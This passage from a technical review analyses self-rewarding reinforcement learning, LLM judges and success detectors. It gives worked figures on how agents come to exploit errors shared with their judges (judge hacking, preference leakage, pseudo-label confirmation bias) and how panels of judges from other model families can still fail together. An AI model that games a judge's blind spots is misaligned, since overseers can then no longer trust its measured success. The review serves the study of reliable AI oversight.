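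In the last column, however, every method that didn't use the answer key, including the ensemble, solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model. We would expect this from sharpening, as in the example with 100 questions. The drop is smaller for the ensemble because its two policies make somewhat different mistakes, but an error that both favour still wins the vote.

### Keeping other answers alive

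A designer can also pay the model to keep several answers in play. In the simplest case that Hwang and Hwang study, an extra term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving n possible answers equal probability, while the agreement reward pulls it towards its favourite. The outcome falls into three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the policy almost always commits to the answer that was most common at the start.
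- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it spreads evenly over all the answers, which is no use either.
- Between these values, the starting distribution decides.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28.

No value of c can correct a wrong majority. The term treats all answers alike, so a trailing answer can never overtake the leader. If the two drew level, both would receive the same push and stay level. Changing the order requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as a check on whether they are correct.

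A bonus for rare answers works in a similar way. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for agreeing plus a bonus of c · ln(8/7), and the eighth earns only a bonus of c · ln 8. The eighth answer earns more than each of the others when c · ln 7 > 1, or c > 0.51.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, 66% to 79% of the tracked problems had collapsed onto a single answer without the bonus, compared with at most 2% with the bonus at c = 0.6. The same bonus failed when they added it after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because at that point it needs to be two to three times larger.

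The bonus prevented collapse but lowered accuracy on a single attempt, which was 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. A correct answer appeared among 32 attempts for 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% for the model before any training. On these problems, which were deliberately chosen to be difficult, a developer with a decent way to choose among answers would have done better not to train at all. The test involved only one family of models, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

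### The case for self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical defence. They analyse a model that, in each of T rounds, learns from n examples with the log-probability of its whole response as the reward. Let y* be the response to which the final model gives the highest probability. Their main theorem states that, with high probability,

P[π_T(y* | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

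The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. κ₀ is the average of one divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely response, so it is large when that probability tends to be low. In this theorem, c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses.

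The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout, that the class of models contains the best solution to the training objective, and that the KL weight β is at most about 1/√n. The last condition allows very strong sharpening. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the exponent in the sharpening formula is 101, so an exact update would turn a 2-to-1 lead into a 2¹⁰¹-to-1 lead.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor start stops mattering. But a poor start here means only that the model is initially unsure, and the theorem doesn't address whether y* is correct. A model that gives 99.9% of its probability to the shared error in the ten-answer example counts as a success. The theorem doesn't support their description of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, and is closer to a proof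 that the favourite answer will reliably take over.

The benefit of repeated rounds is also limited, since going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. This is because c is by definition a floor for the initial model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first.

Experiments by He and colleagues found that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself works when the model's initial confidence tracks correctness, and fails badly when it does not. Across the methods they tried, accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended on the model's starting state rather than on engineering choices. A developer could still train a suitable model for a short time and keep the gains. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, labelled problems from just 1% of the DAPO dataset were enough to find the stopping point.

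Small sets of problems seem to be safer. He et al. report that training on them avoids collapse even when the model's initial preference is wrong on every problem. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest this is because the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, so all its attempts agree, every advantage is zero and training stops by itself. On this explanation, a large set keeps supplying new disagreements, which add to the pressure on the model to find a single answer it can give to every problem.

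He et al. propose predicting how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning by counting the training steps before it collapses, which takes little compute.

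## Do an agent and a judge built on the same base model share their mistakes?

A majority vote fails when most of a model's attempts contain the same error. A separate judge might catch that error, but developers often build the judge on the agent's own base model, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, or train both on related data. Such a judge may share the agent's errors and reward them, even if it is frozen during training.

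Three effects can make such a judge too generous:

- Shared errors: both models have learned the same falsehood, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- Self-preference: the judge gives higher scores to text like its own, even when that text is no better.
- Preference leakage: the judge favours models that learned from its output, even if they have a different base model.

### Measuring shared errors

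Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two models, and e₁₂ the share of questions that both get wrong. Their error correlation is

ρ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

The correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 5%, ρ is 0.44.

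The formula treats two different wrong answers as a shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that tells them apart:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, and κ corrects for this. Suppose the two models above answer four-option questions and choose the same wrong option on 4% of them. They are both right on 85%, so c_obs is 0.89. With c_exp at 0.813, κ is 0.41.

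If one of these models is the agent and the other is a judge that accepts only answers matching its own, the judge misses 40% of the agent's errors, because the agent is wrong on 10% of questions and the judge makes the same mistake on 4% of all questions. An independent judge with the same accuracy would miss about 3% of the agent's errors. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will catch a particular agent's mistakes.

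Language models share many errors, whether or not they are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, Helm, the figures for 71 models were 60% and 33%.

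In a regression on the Hugging Face data, unrelated models of average accuracy gave the same answer in about 40% of the cases where both were wrong. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6, for a total of about 54%. By this rough estimate, switching to an unrelated judge would remove only about a third of the agreement above chance.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tested judges more directly by having nine of them mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the Llama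 model 51%. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This could reflect shared errors or a preference for familiar text, and the study's design doesn't distinguish between them.

### Preference for familiar text

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it didn't depend on the judges being told which model wrote each answer.

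The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based vision-language models showed a positive bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three answer generators after subtracting human scores and the average effect of outside judges. The largest estimate was a bias of 0.035 standard deviations against the judge's own family.

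Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges of models trained on their output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between these students. If W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and W_ij is the rate that judge j gives the same student, their score simplifies to

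½ · [(W_ii − W_ij) / (W_ii + W_ij) + (W_jj − W_ji) / (W_jj + W_ji)]

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The measured scores were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second base model, Qwen-2.5-14B.

A win for one student is a loss for the other, so the score can't show which of the two judges is biased. Both of the high scores involve Gemini. Gemini may be the only judge that strongly favoured its student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that cancel out when the two are compared.

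For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by copying whole answers. When the large models instead chose the better of two answers and the students trained on those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. A judge that supplies rewards works more like this second setup, so copying experiments probably overstate the risk for reinforcement learning. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

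Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' text, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy.

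### Why training makes shared errors matter more

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and the judge accepts every right answer. If the judge also accepts 10% of the wrong answers, it rewards 73 answers, of which 3 (4.1%) are wrong. If it accepts 50% of the wrong answers, it rewards 85, of which 15 (17.6%) are wrong.

Running the same judge again can't lower either figure, because it would accept the same answers. A second judge that independently missed 10% of the wrong answers would cut the 4.1% to 0.4%. If it missed 80% of the errors that the first judge missed, the figure would fall only to 3.3%.

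Training on the judge's verdicts has a similar effect. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly 70% of the time. Under the simple policy gradient from the previous section, two answers that earn the same reward keep the same ratio, while rejected answers become rarer. The agent's accuracy therefore rises to 95.9% if the judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers, or 82.4% if it accepts 50%.

This is an improvement, but the judge now accepts every remaining error, so further training against it can't help. Its miss rate has risen from 10% or 50% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed. A judge that misses 10% of errors is useful in a one-off evaluation, where it finds the other 90%, but not for checking an agent that has been trained against it. Removing the remaining errors requires a check with different blind spots, such as an unrelated judge or a human audit.

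The calculation also assumes that the agent only chooses among its initial answers. Real training can produce new wrong answers that the judge accepts, which would make the result worse.

The evidence above on correlated errors and self-preference comes from finished models. Li and colleagues trained the students, but not with rewards from the judges that later assessed them. Goel and colleagues also ran a supervised experiment in which stronger models learned from weaker models' labels. The stronger models gained more when their mistakes were less similar to those of the weaker models, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

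Other researchers have trained agents against a judge and measured what happened. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using frozen judges from three families. Wang measured how far each judge's miss rate rose as a fraction of how far it could rise:

h = (miss rate − initial miss rate) / (1 − initial miss rate)

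| Judge | Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one, before training | h after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The Qwen judge, which is related to the agent, held up best, the opposite of what that relation alone would predict. It was also the best judge at the start, and within each family the larger judge held up better than the smaller one. A judge's skill can evidently matter more than whether it is related to the agent, at least for small models on arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show that using a related judge is harmless, because no unrelated judge had the same initial skill as the Qwen judge. The results also don't cover agents that are clearly stronger than their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies that case within one family by training Gemini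 2.5 Flash against a frozen copy of the weaker Flash Lite.

### Does a judge from another family help?

Models from different families make less correlated errors than models from the same family, but the correlation is still substantial. Among 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones* (2026), it averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of that correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted.

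Average correlations can also understate how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions and found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38. On the first set, all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of questions, about 30 times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation. The excess remained when the pool contained only one model per provider.

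*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a much lower correlation for one pair, 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations of around 0.90 with each other. The paper measures how far responses deviate on a fidelity score rather than whether answers are wrong, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that a developer should measure the correlation for a particular pair of models rather than assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

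More capable models seem to share more errors. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Faulty answer keys may account for part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and such cases make up more of the apparent errors as real ones become rarer.

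*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether other judges also accept the errors an agent learns from one judge. Qwen3-4B wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them itself, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while their true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to judges not used in the training.

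| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the agent's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three runs, and the panel's figure after training averaged 65% across all three. Llama was much less affected than the Qwen judges, but Gemma was not, after accounting for how little room its acceptance rate had to rise. Using a judge from a different model family therefore helped in one of two cases.

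Using the three-family panel as the reward also failed. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the larger Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, also accepted more of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across judges reduces errors peculiar to one judge but leaves errors that all the judges share.

Zhou deliberately weakened the agent by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. When the agent could reason, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the agent's true accuracy after training was 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

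Judges from different model families can also reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training. Llama then refused 98% of such questions that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. When one of four judges from different labs rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When answers were judged by a majority vote of five judges, the two trained models still refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals they had known.

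Over-rewards spread much less in these runs. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The students had mostly memorised particular wrong answers. This is reassuring about errors that only one judge makes, but the comparison can't detect errors that all the judges share.

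Changing how the judge works may help more than changing its model family. When Zhou had Qwen3-4B write its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, the model accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those questions.

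The conditions favoured this remedy. The judge and the agent had the same base model, but the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the agent could not reason and solved only 20%. A judge that shared the agent's limitations would repeat more of its mistakes. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped judges with 8 billion parameters but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

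## What happens when a success detector is retrained on the agent's own attempts?

A program can rarely check whether an agent that controls a robot arm or a phone has completed its task, so developers train a success detector, a model that classifies recorded attempts as successes or failures. If they later retrain the detector on the agent's own attempts, they create a retraining loop, whose effect depends heavily on who labels those attempts.

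The labels can come from the detector itself, from a stronger model, or from something neither model can alter, such as a person or a real experiment. Early detectors relied on labels from people. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the gear?" about short video clips. Human raters marked the frame at which each attempt first succeeded, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The simulated household tasks alone required 546,887 labelled attempts by people and trained agents. Du and colleagues report that their detector beat purpose-built ones on unfamiliar instructions and camera views. Handling unfamiliar inputs well reduces the need for new labels, but an agent in training can also produce failures that nobody has seen before.

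### How a detector confirms its own mistakes

Pseudo-labelling means training a model on labels that it produced itself. Suppose the detector gives an attempt a probability p of being a success, and the attempt gets the label 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under the usual training loss, the attempt pushes the detector's logit in proportion to

label − p

At p = 0.7 the push is +0.3, and at p = 0.3 it is −0.3. Each verdict therefore moves further in the direction it already leaned, whether or not it was right. This is confirmation bias, and it resembles the way sharpening makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. Pseudo-labelling can still help, because what the detector learns from clear cases may carry over to unclear ones.

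The agent's training makes the bias worse. For example, a robot that has to put a cup in a sink might succeed in 20 of 100 attempts, leave the cup hidden behind the tap in 10 and fail obviously in 70. Suppose the detector accepts 18 of the successes, 8 of the hidden cups and none of the obvious failures. If the robot learns to imitate the accepted attempts, about 69% of its next attempts will succeed, and the rest will leave the cup behind the tap.

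A frozen detector would still favour the real successes slightly, since it accepts 90% of them and 80% of the hidden cups. Their share would rise to 72% in the next round and 74% in the one after. If the detector instead retrains on its own labels and can't tell the two kinds of attempt apart, it learns to accept them all, because most are labelled "success". The share of real successes then stays at 69%.

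### How often a "success" label is right

If the agent rarely succeeds, most of the attempts that even a fairly accurate detector labels as successes can be failures. The table shows 1,000 attempts judged by a detector that correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 10% of failures as successes.

| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Positive labels that are correct |
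|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The detector's overall accuracy is 90% in every row. But when only 5% of attempts succeed, most of the attempts it accepts are failures. These failures then become training data for an agent that imitates accepted attempts, and for a detector that is retrained on them as examples of success.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

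odds that a positive label is correct = s/(1 − s) × t/f

where s is the agent's success rate, t is the share of successes that the detector accepts, and f is the share of failures that it accepts. Here t/f is 9, so at a 20% success rate the odds are 0.25 × 9, or 2.25 to 1.

If t and f stay constant, the labels get better as the agent improves. Harder tasks can cancel this benefit. *WebRL* (2024), which trains open language models to use websites, combines a learned success detector with new tasks generated from the agent's failed attempts. Such tasks are useful practice, but if the agent usually fails them too, a smaller share of the detector's positive labels will be correct.

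### A phone agent whose detector labels its own data

In *UI-Genie*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to operate Android phones, along with a detector that scores both single actions and whole attempts. Both started from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The detector first learned from 458,000 examples based on public datasets of human demonstrations. Three rounds of exploration then added 59,000 examples.

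During exploration, the agent proposed ten actions at each step, and the detector's scores determined which five partial attempts continued. The finished attempts that the detector judged successful were added to the agent's training data, and every step in them became a positive example for retraining the detector. The detector influenced both which attempts the agent finished and how they were labelled. If it wrongly gave a good first step a low score, the agent might never finish the attempt that could have revealed the mistake.

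For failed attempts, the agent tried five continuations from each intermediate step, and the step was labelled correct if the detector judged that any of them completed the task. This gives the detector information it didn't have when it judged the step, and a finished task is often easier to recognise than a promising action. But it also gives the detector five chances to pass a failure by mistake. If it does so 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, a step from which all five continuations fail has a 41% chance of being labelled correct (1 − 0.9⁵). Errors on similar screens are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

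The agent's success rate on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, rose from 18.1% to 38.7% over the three rounds. The detector's score for judging single steps rose from 68.2% to 79.6%, so the loop evidently didn't collapse. The figures don't separate the benefit of retraining the detector from that of giving the agent more data.

The detector's score also came from a fixed test set, which makes the rounds comparable but doesn't measure accuracy on the agent's latest attempts. Most of the test set came from existing human demonstrations, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while real attempts at difficult tasks contain far more failures.

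The final detector's F1 score was 84.3% on whole attempts at tasks with fewer than five steps, but 70.5% on those with more than ten. F1 combines the share of successes caught with the share of positive labels that are correct. On a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, a detector that catches 70.5% of successes and passes 29.5% of failures would score 70.5%. But if the agent succeeded on 5% of its attempts, only about 11% of that detector's positive labels would be correct. The third round of training concentrated on previously failed tasks and new ones with more than ten steps, where the share of correct positive labels is likely to be lowest. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector sometimes lets failed attempts into the training data.

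### A robot whose detector learns from people

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used human labels to retrain the success detector for a robot arm. The arm attempted five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. Real attempts are slow, so the researchers also used a world model, which generates video of what would happen if the robot took a given series of actions. The agent practised in the generated video, and the detector picked out successful attempts for it to imitate.

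Each of the two rounds began with 50 real attempts per kind of task, which the researchers labelled as successes or failures. They used these attempts to improve the world model in both rounds, but fine-tuned the detector only in the first.

Here a false success can arise either because the detector misclassifies a video or because it correctly classifies a video in which the world model shows a success that wouldn't happen in reality. Guo and colleagues tested the world model on 50 clips of real interactions and the detector on 40 attempts that they labelled by hand.

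| Component | Real successes identified as successes | Real failures identified as successes |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained on expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| World model also trained on the agent's attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |
| Detector giving a direct yes or no | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 |

Training on the agent's real failures almost eliminated the world model's optimism. A direct "yes" from the detector was weak evidence of success, multiplying the odds by only about 1.5. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only when the detector gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives.

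A stricter threshold also rejects more real successes. Suppose that in our earlier example it lowered the share of successes the detector accepts from 90% to 60%, and the share of failures it accepts from 10% to 2%. At a 5% success rate, the share of positive labels that are correct would rise from 32% to 61%. Losing some successes is acceptable when the world model can generate 500 attempts per task. The threshold is less useful for a detector that retrains on its own labels, because confirmation bias can push the scores of its false positives above 0.8 as well.

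On the real robot, the average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, a gain of 40.8 percentage points (the abstract says 39.2). An agent that trained only on successful real attempts reached 75.2%, so the generated attempts added 11.6 points. The two trained agents' averages each come from 250 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The number of attempts behind the untrained agent's average is unclear. The researchers didn't report the detector's accuracy by round, so we can't tell whether it became less reliable as the agent changed.

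### A stronger model as the judge

A stronger model could label the attempts instead of a person. It wouldn't necessarily repeat the detector's mistakes, but it would make its own. A more capable general model also isn't necessarily a better success detector. On whole attempts in Xiao and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, compared with 82.1% for their much smaller trained detector. The test favoured their detector, though, because they made many of the failed attempts by corrupting successful ones, as they had for the detector's training data.

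*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what can happen during training. Its method, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, so GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, predicts how much each change would help, and that prediction is used as the reward. GPT-6 Sol's weights stay fixed, but its prompt includes the results of real experiments.

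In one version, the judge kept the same 100 experimental records throughout. It ranked pairs of the agent's proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% of the time by step 128, worse than guessing. Training had favoured proposals that the judge overestimated, so a high score increasingly indicated a mistake. A smaller detector trained on the judge's predictions would have learned the same errors.

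In one such mistake, the judge rewarded a change to the amount of text that a small model called NanoChat processed before each update. The judge gave the change a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, but its real effect was equivalent to −1.46. The share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64.

### Adding real outcomes during training

In the full method, Lin and colleagues paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64 to run some of the agent's current proposals as real experiments. They chose 100 proposals in all, from those the judge rated highly, and added the results to the judge's records. This is technically an input loop, but the records serve the same purpose as new training data, and the labels come from real experiments.

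The first batch included seven proposals with the bad NanoChat change, and five of them made the model worse. The judge then gave the change a reward of −1.66. The agent kept proposing it more often until step 24, but its share of proposals fell to 8% by step 64.

To check that the new records were responsible, the researchers had the judge score the same proposals once with the old records and once with the updated ones. The table shows the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly.

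| Training step | Original records | Updated records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
| 128 | 44% | 61% |

This is unusually good evidence because it compares the judge's scores for the current agent's proposals with real results. The updated judge was still far from reliable. At the steps with reported figures, 30% to 36% of the proposals it rewarded above their group's average were actually below average, compared with 55% for the unchanged judge at step 128.

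The method also uses pseudo-labels in one place, the histories of past experiments that the agent reads. Some of the results in these histories are the judge's predictions. These predictions never enter the judge's own records, so its earlier guesses can't serve as evidence for later ones.

Running only highly rated proposals works well for finding ones the judge overrates, but it rarely finds good ones the judge underrates. The researchers compared this approach with two alternatives, each with 200 real experiments in total. The gains are average reductions in error on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

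| Records given to the judge | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 100 initial, then 100 highly rated current proposals | 17.06 |
| 100 initial and 100 random records, fixed throughout | 14.76 |
| 100 initial, then 100 randomly chosen current proposals | 10.84 |

Randomly selecting from the agent's current proposals did worse than never updating the records. However, this result depends heavily on one family of models, OLMo, which made up 29 of the 60 test cases. The average gain on OLMo was 7.39 with highly rated proposals and −6.37 with random ones. That difference alone lowers the overall average for random selection by about 6.7, slightly more than the 6.2 gap between the two methods.

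Lin and colleagues trace the OLMo failure largely to one experiment. A randomly chosen proposal replaced part of the model's attention mechanism and happened to improve performance on its training task by 1.43%. The judge began to reward the same change elsewhere, and by step 96 it appeared in 53% of the proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it usually made the models worse. As in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, correct labels on the agent's own choices did not prevent the reward from going wrong.

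## What happens when the agent and its judge are trained together?

The success detectors above were separate models, which their developers retrained between rounds of exploration. In a shared-model loop, one model does both jobs.

### One model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades agreed with human rankings. The resulting model, M₁, then went through this procedure:

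1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M₁ writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M₁ grades every answer out of 5 against a rubric, three times, and averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a training pair, unless they tie.

Training on these pairs produces M₂, which repeats the steps to produce M₃. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

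−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the winning answer, y⁻ is the losing one and π_ref is the model at the start of the round. The formula has the same shape as the loss for a reward model, with changes in the policy's own log-probabilities in place of scores.

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
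| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to M₁ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rate doubled, and the model also became a slightly better judge without any further human grades. But most of its improvement as a judge came from the human grading examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0 points. Only M₁ and M₂ graded training data, and their agreement with human rankings differed by 1.7 points, so a run that kept M₁ as the judge throughout might well have produced similar results.

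The model got slightly worse on the tests in the last two rows of the table, which have answer keys. Yuan, Pang and colleagues suggest this is because their training prompts had little to do with the skills tested. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

The proof by Fu and colleagues doesn't cover this procedure, because M₁ applies a rubric and writes out a grade instead of using its own log-probabilities.

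### A judge that became easier to satisfy

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding soon stops working because the training improves the model's answers but not its grading. In the paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers per prompt and grades each 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model compares its own judgements in pairs to decide which are more accurate. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst of these judgements, as well as on the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the method uses the shortest of the highly graded answers as the preferred one in each pair.

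The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The untrained model scored 22.9%.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Self-rewarding with judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Plain self-rewarding had almost stalled by the fourth round, while the version with judge training was still improving. It is hard to attribute the whole difference to judge training, because the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and the two methods were nearly level after the third. By the fourth round, the two judges agreed with GPT-4 about equally often (64.5% and 64.4%) when each picked its own best and worst answers. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked beforehand, agreement was 57.4% and 53.0%, but with only 170 pairs this difference could be due to chance. SPPO, a comparable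 method that used an external reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8% from the same starting model.

Training the judge also had the side effect of teaching it to give high grades. When the model compared two of its own judgements with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. To check this, the researchers had each round's judge grade answers from the same original, untrained model. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

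A judge that adds the same amount to every grade does harm here only because the scale stops at 5; without a maximum, the addition would make no difference, as with GRPO. If four answers deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5, a judge that is one point too generous gives them 3, 4, 5 and 5, and no longer separates the best two. The model partly avoided this by awarding grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The paper still lists the crowding of grades near the maximum as a limitation.

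### Lag and adaptation

If the judge falls behind the agent, it still applies standards it learned on older answers and overrates the agent's new tricks. It can also adapt too readily and learn to reward whatever the agent already does.

Let R_t(π) be the average score that the judge of round t gives to the answers of policy π. The change in average reward from one round to the next splits exactly into two parts:

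R_{t+1}(π_{t+1}) − R_t(π_t) = [R_t(π_{t+1}) − R_t(π_t)] + [R_{t+1}(π_{t+1}) − R_t(π_{t+1})]

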